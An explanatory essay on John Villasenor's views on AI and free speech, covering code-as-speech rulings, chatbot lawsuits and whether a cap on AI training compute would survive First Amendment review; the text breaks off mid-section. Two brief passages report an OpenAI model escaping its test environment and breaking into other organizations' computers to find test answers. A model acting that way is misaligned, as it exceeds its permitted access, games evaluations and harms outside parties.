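# John Villasenor on artificial intelligence and the First Amendment

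## Villasenor's writings and the free-speech rules they rely on

John Villasenor is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who writes about technology and the law. A small part of his writing concerns how artificial intelligence is affected by the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. In short pieces for general readers, he has considered whether a legislature may limit the size of AI models when people use them to write and paint, and whether it may ban deepfakes, the AI-made or AI-altered media that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. He reached a view on deepfakes in 2019, well before ChatGPT. On model size, he set out the two sides without choosing between them.

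### Career and works

All three of Villasenor's degrees, a bachelor's from the University of Virginia and a master's and doctorate from Stanford, are in electrical engineering, according to UCLA Luskin, the university's public affairs school. Before joining UCLA, he worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on ways of imaging the earth from space. He is now professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management, according to UCLA Law's profile page, *John Villasenor*. He also founded and co-directs the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, which the law and engineering schools have run together since 2020. He has been a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, since 2011, according to the engineering school's profile, UCLA Samueli's *John Villasenor*. His engineering training may explain why, in his writing on AI, he asks what a computation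 is for before he asks how the law treats it.

Villasenor's earliest work on the subject is "Technology and the Role of Intent in Constitutionally Protected Expression", which appeared in volume 39 of the *Harvard Journal of Law and Public Policy* in 2016. Several free-speech rules depend on intent, meaning the speaker's state of mind, and are awkward to apply when a machine composes the words.

Villasenor then wrote two commentaries for Brookings in 2019. In February, Villasenor (2019) argued in *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and the uncertain future of truth*, among other things, that laws aimed specifically at deepfakes are hard to draft without raising First Amendment problems. In June, Villasenor (2019) discussed elections and the policies social media companies might adopt in *Deepfakes, social media, and the 2020 election*. He did not discuss the First Amendment there and had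 little reason to, since it restricts governments and leaves private companies free to set their own rules. He returned to deepfakes that August on a Brookings (2019) podcast. His 2022 article in a Northwestern law journal, on censorship of online information about abortion, concerns the First Amendment but not AI.

The most important item is Villasenor's (2023) short essay *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, which *Scientific American* published on September 26, 2023. A right to compute would be a right to run computations free of some government limits. The essay contains the two-sided argument about model size.

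He does not seem to have published an article on AI and speech since. The later papers that UCLA Law lists deal with patents, trade secrets and the practice of law, and his May 2025 testimony to Congress was also about trade secrets. The closest is an interview about deepfake pornography, which the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy features at the top of its *Publications* page. Movieguide's *Can Legislation Stop Deepfake Porn?* reproduces remarks to *USA Today* in which he warned that well-intentioned bills can do "collateral damage" and so invite legal challenges, though he added that he had not studied all the laws in detail. He has not claimed to offer a theory of AI and speech, and there is little material for one in his work on the subject, which consists of one law review article that predates generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) and a handful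 of commentaries.

### How a court works through a free-speech case

Villasenor summarizes the general law in one paragraph of the *Scientific American* essay. He writes that "speech" includes painting, photography, music and drama as well as talk, and that government has more freedom to enact content-neutral laws than laws that target particular content. He assumes but does not mention levels of scrutiny and unprotected categories, which come from decades of Supreme Court decisions. His arguments are hard to follow without them. The First Amendment names only Congress, but courts apply the same rule to states and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment, so his main example can be a city ordinance.

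A judge first asks whether the law affects expression at all. Talking and writing plainly count as expression. For conduct, the Supreme Court set out a test in 1974, in the case of a college student named Spence who had taped a peace sign to an American flag and hung it upside down from his apartment, contrary to a Washington state law on flag desecration. The Court asked whether Spence meant to convey a particular message and whether onlookers were likely to understand it. It answered yes to both and ruled for him. Read strictly, that test would exclude much art, since few people could put the message of an abstract painting into words. In 1995, in a case about a Boston parade, the Court said that expression does not need such a clear message. Villasenor's own list, which includes painting and music, fits this broader reading.

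Much of what computers do falls outside even that. Villasenor regards the software that steers a driverless car, for example, as purely functional because it moves a vehicle and communicates nothing. Chatbots are harder to classify. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounts that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties settled before getting a firmer answer. At a September briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do when they build a chatbot is expressive, but that it does not follow that everything is.

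Courts can also avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies. In January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that First Amendment scrutiny applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market, and then upheld the law. *What Counts as Speech in the First Place?* (2010), an article in the *Pepperdine Law Review*, argues that courts often create needless problems when they assume something is speech but leave it unprotected in the end. One problem is presumably that the next litigant with a similar case still doesn't know whether the First Amendment applies.

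If the law does touch expression, the judge asks whether it depends on what people are expressing. In Villasenor's example, a city may pass a content-neutral ordinance limiting the volume of all amplified outdoor music, even though performing is expressive, but not a content-based ordinance limiting the volume of only one genre. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, adds a distinction that Villasenor leaves out, between content-based laws that favor no side and laws that discriminate by viewpoint. An ordinance that limited the volume of only those songs that mock the mayor would be viewpoint-based, and courts are more hostile to viewpoint-based laws than to any other restriction on speech.

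Real ordinances are seldom so easy to label. In 2015 the Supreme Court found a town's sign code content-based because it set different limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to an event. The challengers did not have to show that the town disliked any message. In 2022 the Court held that Austin, Texas, was acting neutrally when it treated billboards advertising something elsewhere differently from signs advertising the premises they stood on, even though an inspector has to read a sign to tell which kind it is. A neutrally worded law can also count as content-based if legislators passed it because they disagreed with what people were saying. Lawyers fight hard over the label because it usually determines how strictly a court will review the law.

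The level of scrutiny determines how strong a justification the government must give for a law that restricts speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and it loses if a less restrictive measure would work. The government usually loses under this test. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, which must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than needed, but need not be the least restrictive option. New York City won on this basis in 1989, after it required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician to keep the noise down.

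The New York case is close to Villasenor's example. He says without qualification that a volume limit on amplified music does not violate the First Amendment, but he leaves out the test such a limit has to pass. It survives because it passes intermediate scrutiny, and a city that limited music to the volume of a whisper could fail. He also leaves out the test for the one-genre ordinance, which would be unconstitutional, as he writes, because the city could hardly find a compelling reason for it.

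Intermediate scrutiny also applies to many laws that aim at something other than speech but hinder it as a side effect, which lawyers call an incidental burden. The model case is from 1968, when the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. The Court reasoned that the government needed the cards intact to run the draft, whatever O'Brien meant by burning his. Much of the 2023 essay depends on this idea, since supporters of a cap on AI computing would call the cap's effect on artists incidental and opponents would disagree.

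Strict scrutiny of content-based laws has one large exception, for categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. A judge has to decide whether the speech at issue falls into one of them. Justia's *Government Restraint of Content of Expression*, a page of the annotated Constitution, traces the idea to a 1942 decision, in which the Court called these categories "well-defined and narrowly limited". They include defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and fraud, which is a deliberate falsehood that tricks people out of money or something else of value. They also include true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group, and incitement, which is speech meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so.

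The Court has become very reluctant to add to the list of exceptions. In 2010 it refused to add depictions of animal cruelty and described the historical exceptions as "a few limited areas", a line quoted in Kendrick's *Free Speech and Guilty Minds* (2014). Falsehood alone is not an exception. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, a federal judge who ruled against a California law on election deepfakes wrote that even knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm are the type of speech the First Amendment protects. A legislature also may not choose freely which speech to punish within an exception. For instance, it may punish libel, but it may not punish only libel of the government.

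Several of the categories depend on the speaker's state of mind, the subject of Villasenor's 2016 article. Kendrick points out that the same words can be unprotected incitement if the speaker meant to set off immediate violence or lawbreaking, and protected advocacy if the speaker did not. Public officials who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that negligence is not enough to make a statement a true threat, as Law360's *Justices Say Intent Must Be Proven In 'True Threat' Cases* reported, though recklessness is.

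Because a chatbot has no state of mind that a court knows how to examine, Sunstein looks for the human being involved. Suppose Jones asks ChatGPT for a libelous statement about a neighbor and posts the result. A court should treat Jones like a journalist who reposts another journalist's libel, and ask whether Jones knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was. Sunstein admits it is not yet clear what it would mean for AI to spread unprotected speech "on its own".

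Villasenor otherwise holds that speech that is unprotected when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from AI. He thinks the government might well be free to require developers to keep their systems from disseminating libel, extortion or false advertising. But he doubts that it could just forbid generative AI to produce "speech that is unprotected by the First Amendment", because the case law is so intricate that such a statute might be unconstitutionally vague.

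### Covered speech can still lose

A speaker can still lose when the First Amendment applies if the government justifies its law, and how hard that is varies enormously. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas as books and films do, through characters, dialogue, plot and music. It refused to create a new unprotected category for violent material sold to children and applied strict scrutiny. The ban failed because the state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and because the law did not cover violent books or cartoons. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, treats *Brown* as the guide for new communications technologies. TikTok, by contrast, lost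 its case even though the Court assumed the First Amendment applied. The Court classed the sale-or-leave law as content-neutral and accepted the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China.

The same holds in writing on AI. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, believes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, but that the law may punish outputs whose content the First Amendment does not protect. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that AI outputs are not protected speech, but that rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, must still pass a milder form of review. Deciding that AI outputs are not protected speech may therefore not settle whether the government can regulate them.

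Commentators disagree about how far the government may go in regulating chatbots. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), the advocacy group TechFreedom discusses a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot platform Character.ai and argues that people can recognize the tragedy and still hold to First Amendment principles. It points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly faced lawsuits over disturbing speech. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that recent decisions leave legislatures room to require accounts, age checks and parental oversight for chatbots. One of them, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), supports his reading. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites, and it applied intermediate scrutiny even though the law singled out sites by their content. But the Court relied on states' existing power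 to keep such material from minors. Most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is not of that kind, so an age check for chatbots in general would need another defense, perhaps that it is content-neutral.

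## When code, computation and AI outputs count as speech

In the Scientific American essay, Villasenor argues that a programmer may be expressing something by writing code, but that whether running the code is also expressive is a separate question and depends on what the computation is for.

Villasenor gives two contrasting examples. *Unsupervised*, by the artist Refik Anadol, is a 24-foot-square display of shifting AI-generated images that went up at New York's Museum of Modern Art in late 2022. Anadol trained a model on the museum's collection, and the model keeps producing new images from what it learned. The program only produces images for visitors to look at, so the computation serves an expressive purpose. Engineers who write the software for a driverless car may well express ideas too, since another engineer can read their code and learn from it. But when the software runs, it only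 drives the car, so Villasenor concludes that laws on the operation of driverless cars do not implicate the First Amendment.

Taken literally, that conclusion is a little too broad. A law that forbade driverless cars to carry people to political rallies would regulate how the cars operate, and a court would surely apply the First Amendment to it. But the rights at stake would belong to the passengers, so the example doesn't undermine what Villasenor says about the software.

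### Three appeals courts on code

Villasenor supports the claim about writing code by noting that three federal appeals courts have concluded that code can receive First Amendment protection. He names the courts but not the cases, which are *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999), *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001).

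*Bernstein* and *Junger* arose from export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed a license. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. The holding covered only encryption software in source-code form, as people in the field use it. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, the government loosened its rules, and no new ruling followed. The opinion is therefore not a precedent, and Villasenor notes that it was withdrawn.

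Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but might need a license to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". Villasenor quotes that sentence but does not mention that the court chose intermediate scrutiny because the export rules were aimed at what the code does, as Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) point out in *Intentionally Unintentional*. The court did not decide whether the rules passed, because the government had since changed them, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

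In *Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld a restriction on distributing it. Eric Corley published a hacker magazine and posted DeCSS on its website. The program removes the encryption from DVDs so that people can copy the films. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute that bans the distribution of tools for defeating copy protection. Someone who downloads DeCSS does not need to understand the code or even look at it, because the computer follows the instructions and unlocks the film. The court held that the statute applied to DeCSS because the program could do this, not because of anything the code might convey to a reader. It therefore classed the restriction as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. Atkinson and colleagues report that the D.C. Circuit reasoned the same way about the same statute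 in 2022, even though the government had conceded that code written for people to read is expressive.

These rulings support the modest claim Villasenor cites them for. *Corley* also supports his distinction between writing code and running it, since the court separated what code communicates from what it does. But the case makes that distinction harder to apply and less sharp than it is in the essay, because Corley had only published a program, and the court still counted against him what the program would do when other people ran it. None of the three cases concerned a program whose output was itself a picture or a paragraph.

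### Chatbots that give advice

*Unsupervised* and the driverless car are easy cases. A harder one is a chatbot telling someone whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. The computation looks expressive because it produces sentences for a person to read, but that person is using the chatbot for a practical purpose, to eat safely, much as a passenger uses a car to travel.

Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, recounts that two people went foraging in 1988 with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms it identified as edible, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It also refused to impose a duty on publishers to check the accuracy of what they print. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks courts should treat most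 of what chatbots tell people about problems such as leaky roofs and toothaches in the same way.

If that is right, Villasenor's test has to depend on the immediate purpose of a computation, not the user's ultimate purpose. Otherwise cookbooks would count as functional. On this reading, which goes beyond anything he wrote, software that reads a diabetic's glucose sensor and sets the insulin pump is functional, like the car, while a chatbot that recommends the same dose is producing speech, like the mushroom book. A patient who follows the chatbot's recommendation gets the same dose either way. The argument for treating the two differently is that the patient could have stopped to think, but this argument is weaker when the patient is frightened or young.

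Medical advice would still be subject to some regulation. A psychiatrist who treats patients by talking can be liable for harmful advice, because the law imposes a duty of care on professionals who have a special relationship with the listener. Tone accepts that, but doubts that a chatbot giving general information has such a relationship with its users. He instead compares it to a stranger, whose advice people take at their own risk. The comparison works less well when someone has been describing their symptoms to the chatbot for months.

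Coding help is harder to classify. A chatbot that explains why a program crashes does what a textbook does. If it writes a script for the user, *Junger* suggests that the script is speech, and *Corley* suggests that the government may restrict the script because of what it does. A coding agent may then run the script itself. Tone's example of pure action is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during an internal trial and broke into other organizations' computers to look for the answers to the test. He concludes that the line between saying and doing runs "through the middle of a single system", so courts will have to ask which one a lawsuit targets. Villasenor's distinction works here if applied to each computation separately, but a legislature cannot use it to decide whether chatbots as a class are expressive.

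### The argument from copyright

Villasenor also cites the debate over who should own the copyright in AI output as some evidence that the output is expressive. He makes the point in his own voice, as part of his case against a limit on AI computing. After mentioning the lawsuits over the material used to train AI systems, he turns to the ownership debate and calls it "itself evidence that those works have expressive value".

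The training lawsuits give Villasenor's argument little support. The writers and artists who brought them complain mainly that AI companies copied their work, which is evidence about the value of the models' training material. The ownership debate is more relevant because copyright covers original expression and leaves useful methods and processes to patent law. People who argue over who holds the copyright in an image therefore already assume that the image is expressive.

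American copyright requires a human author, which is an obvious objection to Villasenor's point but does not refute it as he worded it. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register a picture for which he had named his AI system as the sole author. The court ruled against him because the picture had no human author, and it did not have to find that the picture expressed nothing. The US Copyright Office also considers that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to be its author, although people can own what they add to it or how they arrange it.

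Still, not much follows from this point, because copyright and free speech protect different things. A person who reads someone else's poem aloud is plainly speaking but has no copyright in the poem. The software in a driverless car is copyrighted as a literary work, but Villasenor himself thinks that running it is not expressive. The human-author rule also gives his opponents a model for their argument, since it shows that the law can treat a picture as having no author even if it is as striking as any painting.

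### Whether anyone is speaking

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that the First Amendment does not protect what AI systems produce. He starts from the premise that speech is protected only if someone who holds First Amendment rights is communicating. AI systems hold none, because current law gives speech rights only to human beings within the legal reach of the United States. Their outputs could therefore be protected only if the people around the system were communicating through them.

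Salib argues that developers do not communicate through a chatbot's answers, because they build it to produce practically any statement. Most of its answers concern subjects the developers know nothing about, and many express opinions they would reject. Developers also could not reliably make it express their own thoughts, because training produces its internal rules, which no person writes and which are too complex for anyone to read and use to predict the next answer. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' speech. He argues that users do not communicate through the answers either. They ask questions to get something they did not already have, and when one person questions another, the reply is not the questioner's speech. Corporations have speech rights only because the people who make them up do, so a company cannot supply a speaker where no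 human is speaking. He concludes that AI output is nobody's protected speech.

The premise about developers is the easiest to attack. In *AI + 1A*, a TechFreedom paper, Barthold (2026) argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse to do. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media platform can be engaged in expression when it curates other people's posts. A company that trains its chatbot not to praise terrorists has decided something about what the chatbot will say, even if it cannot predict any particular sentence. But the argument for protection is much weaker for some outputs, such as a recipe for lentil soup, in which it is difficult to find the company's editorial judgment.

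Other replies rely on the rights of users. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), allow that output may often be its creators' speech, but they think the stronger ground is the rights of people who use AI, both to speak with its help and to read what it produces. Sunstein argues that if the government forbids someone to create or use a text that came from a prompt, it is regulating a human being, and "it is not relevant that AI generated the text". This seems right for a person who publishes the text, but less so for one who only asked a question and read the answer, since that person has said very little. Salib can accept part of the argument, since he would still have courts review limits on tools for speakers, though less strictly.

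The two camps are closer on the right to read and listen than the title of Salib's article suggests. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. The same argument can be made with a chatbot in place of the foreign sender. Salib grants that people have a First Amendment interest in listening to a speaker who has no rights, but he would give that interest only the same milder review. The 1965 case is a difficulty for him because the listeners won. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, imagines a state that bans chatbot output critical of its governor. Any theory that let such a law stand would be hard to defend, and Salib would presumably have to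 rely on the listeners' interest to argue against it.

Atkinson and colleagues give listeners' rights less weight, arguing that speech requires an intention to communicate and that a language model has none, since it only calculates which words are likely to come next. Without speech, in their view, listeners have nothing to claim a right to, and users have at most a weak claim to see the output. They know of no binding decision that protects anything made without a person's "significant, intentional involvement". One case they cite is a 1983 ruling in which the court declined to consider whether anyone had infringed the freedom of speech of Blackie, a cat whose owners said he could talk.

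They acknowledge some limits to their argument. It covers only general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and they are more willing to protect an output the more closely a developer directs the model toward it. Anadol's installation might well qualify. The law on intent also supports them less than it seems to. Where intent matters to an unprotected category, as it does in incitement, it helps determine whether the speaker loses protection. The requirement that a speaker intend a message comes from cases about conduct, such as Spence's display of an upside-down flag, and a writer doesn't have to prove that intent for a printed sentence.

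Villasenor's 2016 article was about intent, but in the 2023 essay he does not discuss it or say whose speech AI output is. He writes about artists, composers and members of the public who use AI to create things, and users' claim to First Amendment protection is the easiest to defend.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

These arguments reached a court in a case over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. According to the lawsuit, he fell in love with one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and he killed himself in February 2024 after an exchange that he may have taken as encouragement. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for negligence and for supplying a defective product, among other things. The defendants asked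 the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim.

Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She first allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. She then asked whether the users were receiving any speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which courts already protect. Conway replied that the question was how chatbots resemble those media, and that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). She found Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* more helpful. Barrett had wondered whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI tool to remove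 "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful.

That is why she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". This is narrower than a ruling that the output is not speech, and it left the defendants free to raise the argument again once there was evidence.

The mother's lawyers argued that the company must show an intention behind the chatbot's words, and the company answered that words are "pure speech" and need no such proof, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway agreed that the intent test belongs to cases about conduct, but she thought that even pure speech has to be expressive, and she was not satisfied that a chatbot's output was.

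Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, says the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, though she could properly have asked who the speaker was. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she erred, because chatbots communicate ideas as video games do. Goldman also criticizes the companies for relying on listeners' rights in their defense. This let them avoid admitting that they publish what their chatbots produce, which could hurt them in a defamation case. But they gave up some of their best arguments and had to defend a boy's right to receive messages to which he was allegedly addicted.

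Conway also had to decide whether a chatbot app is a product. She held that it is for claims about defects in the app, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. This resembles Villasenor's distinction between functional and expressive, though nothing suggests she had read him. Goldman thinks the division doesn't work in practice, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what the characters say. That argument is persuasive about the complaint that the characters talk too much like humans, but much less so about age checks, which a company can add without changing the dialogue. Goldman's answer was that the government may not require age checks online at all, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld them for pornographic sites.

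Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE supported the request in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No appeals court ruled on the speech question. The parties settled, reportedly together with similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas (Midwestern Citizen, *When Chatbots Talk*). The company was in bankruptcy by October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

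### Rulings since *Garcia*

Courts have mostly avoided the question since then. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over its Bard chatbot, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault. The judge said the case might eventually require the court to address "novel issues" about AI but that ordinary defamation law was enough for now, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation suits are awkward for AI companies because claiming a chatbot's words as their own protected speech makes it easier to hold them responsible for its false statements.

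The ruling closest to Villasenor's way of thinking concerns social media feeds. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, declined to block a state law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. TikTok, Meta and Google had argued that the law burdened their speech and their users'. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, had urged the court to separate clearly expressive curation, such as removing hate speech, from functions that maximize engagement whatever the content. EPIC reports that the court agreed. That distinction, like Villasenor's, depends on what a computation is for. A court that looked only at what reaches the user would have called the feed expressive, because it delivers posts for people to read. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because it was preliminary and because a chatbot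 composes its words, while a feed only ranks other people's.

A more direct test is under way in Florida, where families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 are suing OpenAI. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

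## Whether government may limit the computing used for AI

In the Scientific American essay, Villasenor considers a hypothetical government ban on training or using AI models "beyond a certain size". Such a ban would apply much earlier in a system's development than the chatbot lawsuits do, since they concern what a system told someone after a company had built and released it. He thought a ban "not so far-fetched" in 2023 because thousands of people, including many AI experts, had signed an open letter that March. The signers called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly.

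Villasenor does not say how the law would measure size. Lawmakers have since mostly counted the arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for estimating that count is to multiply the number of weights, a model's adjustable values, by the number of word fragments it trains on, and then by six. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. California uses that figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful models, to decide which developers have to disclose safety information, but the law does not limit how large a model they may train.

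### The two arguments

In Villasenor's account, supporters of a cap would argue as follows:

1. The cap regulates computation, not expression.
2. Using a very large model does not necessarily involve expressing anything.
3. Any effect on artists and others whose expression the cap limits is only incidental.
4. The benefit of preventing the premature development and unchecked deployment of very large models far outweighs that effect.
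5. The cap therefore does not implicate the First Amendment.

Opponents would answer:

1. The strongest calls for regulation concern generative AI, which commonly produces images and writing.
2. Helping people to produce prose, imagery, music and video is a key use of it.
3. One of the most substantial consequences of a cap would therefore be to constrain expression.
4. That burden is far more than incidental.
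5. The First Amendment therefore places some limits on how, and how far, government may restrict AI computation.

Villasenor does not choose between the two arguments. He presents the first as what supporters "would assert" and the second as what artists "could argue", and concludes only that the question needs an answer.

Neither argument would decide a case as it stands. The supporters' fourth premise is irrelevant if the First Amendment doesn't apply, because a court would then have nothing to weigh. It belongs to a fallback argument that the cap is constitutional even if the First Amendment does apply. The opponents conclude only that there are "some limits", and a well-drafted cap might stay within them.

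The two sides also seem to mean different things by "incidental". The opponents treat an incidental burden as a small one, but in free-speech law it means a side effect, which can be large. The Supreme Court found in 2011 that a Vermont law on prescription records imposed more than an incidental burden because it singled out drug companies and their marketing. So a cap could hamper artists a great deal and still burden them only incidentally. The opponents would do better to argue that the cap singles out expression, or that it restricts more expression than the government needs to.

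### The O'Brien test

The Supreme Court's test from the draft-card case has four parts. The government must have the constitutional power to pass the law. The law must further an important or substantial interest, and that interest must be unrelated to suppressing free expression. The law must also restrict expression no more than is essential to further that interest.

Congress would easily satisfy the first part, since it can regulate interstate commerce and AI companies sell their services nationwide. A state might have more trouble, because the Constitution limits how much it may burden commerce in other states. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said at a 2024 session for congressional staff, summarized in Brookings' *Constitutional Constraints on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that nothing about developing a model is specific to one state.

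Preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest. But in a 1994 case about cable television, the Court's lead opinion said that the government must also show that the harm is real and that the law will directly and materially reduce it. In 2023 the argument against very large models consisted mostly of forecasts. The government could now point to events such as the OpenAI model that broke into other organizations' computers during a test. It could also cite the TikTok case, in which the Court deferred to official predictions about national security. But it would still have to show that the danger comes from the amount of computing and not from poor safeguards.

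The third part depends on the reason for the cap. If legislators fear that a model will escape its developers' control, their interest has nothing to do with anyone's ideas. But the open letter's first question was whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". A cap passed for that reason would fail the third part, and the court would then apply strict scrutiny. The fear that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify, because the harm comes through what the model tells someone. Villasenor mentions only the "alleged benefits" of a cap, so the supporters he describes could be relying on any of these fears.

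Courts don't read "essential" in the fourth part literally. They ask only whether the law burdens much more speech than necessary. A cap on computing is crude even by this standard, because it would stop a huge weather-forecasting model but allow a small model trained on dangerous biology. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, partly because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures. Opponents of a cap would argue that the government had not seriously tried testing and safeguards.

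On the other hand, a cap would leave artists with many tools. Villasenor's example of AI art, *Unsupervised*, runs on a model that took less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations to train. A ban on using large models would be harder to defend than a ban on training them, because it would take away tools that people already use. Villasenor includes both bans in the same hypothetical law, but a court might well uphold only one of them.

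### Ink, paper and a bookshop

People also need computing to produce expression, much as a newspaper needs ink. The Supreme Court has decided two cases that bear on laws of this kind, with different outcomes.

In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a state tax on the ink and paper that publications used. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the company that brought the case paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court saw no sign that legislators meant to punish the company. But it reasoned that a government that can tax the press separately can threaten it, and that Minnesota could have raised the money through a general tax.

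In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop for a year because a deputy had seen prostitution on the premises. The closure would have stopped the sale of books, but the Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, since prostitution is not expression and the state would have closed any other shop for the same reason. The Court allowed an exception for laws aimed at non-expressive activity that inevitably single out people engaged in expression, and gave *Minneapolis Star* as the example.

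A cap on computing has features of both cases. It would apply to any large training run, whatever the model was for, as New York's law applied to any building. But most of the companies that train at the largest scale make models that produce text and speech, and a high threshold would leave everyone else alone, as Minnesota's exemption did. Opponents have a stronger argument in who would bear the burden than in its size. The supporters' best answer is that the danger of very large models justifies treating them differently, whereas Minnesota had no good reason to single out ink and paper. The Court accepted a similar answer in the cable case. Congress had singled out cable companies because they control which channels reach a subscriber's home, and the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. A court would probably apply the same standard to a cap that rested on evidence of danger.

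### Three invented laws

Much depends on how a legislature words the law. Consider three invented laws, none of them Villasenor's.

The first law forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is neutral on its face, so a court would apply the O'Brien test if it applied the First Amendment at all. The law would have a fair chance of surviving if the government had good evidence of danger, and a better chance if it also expired after a year or two or exempted models that passed safety tests. A permanent cap that stayed in place regardless of evidence of safety might fail the fourth part of the test.

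The second law sets the same cap but applies it only to models that generate text or images. A company could still train a model of any size to design proteins or drive cars. This is close to the tax on ink and paper, because the legislature has singled out expressive uses. The limit would also be hard to justify as a protection against biological weapons, since a model that designs proteins may be more dangerous than one that generates images. The government could reply that models trained on language are the ones that can plan and carry out an attack, but that would not explain the limit on image generators, so the law would probably fail.

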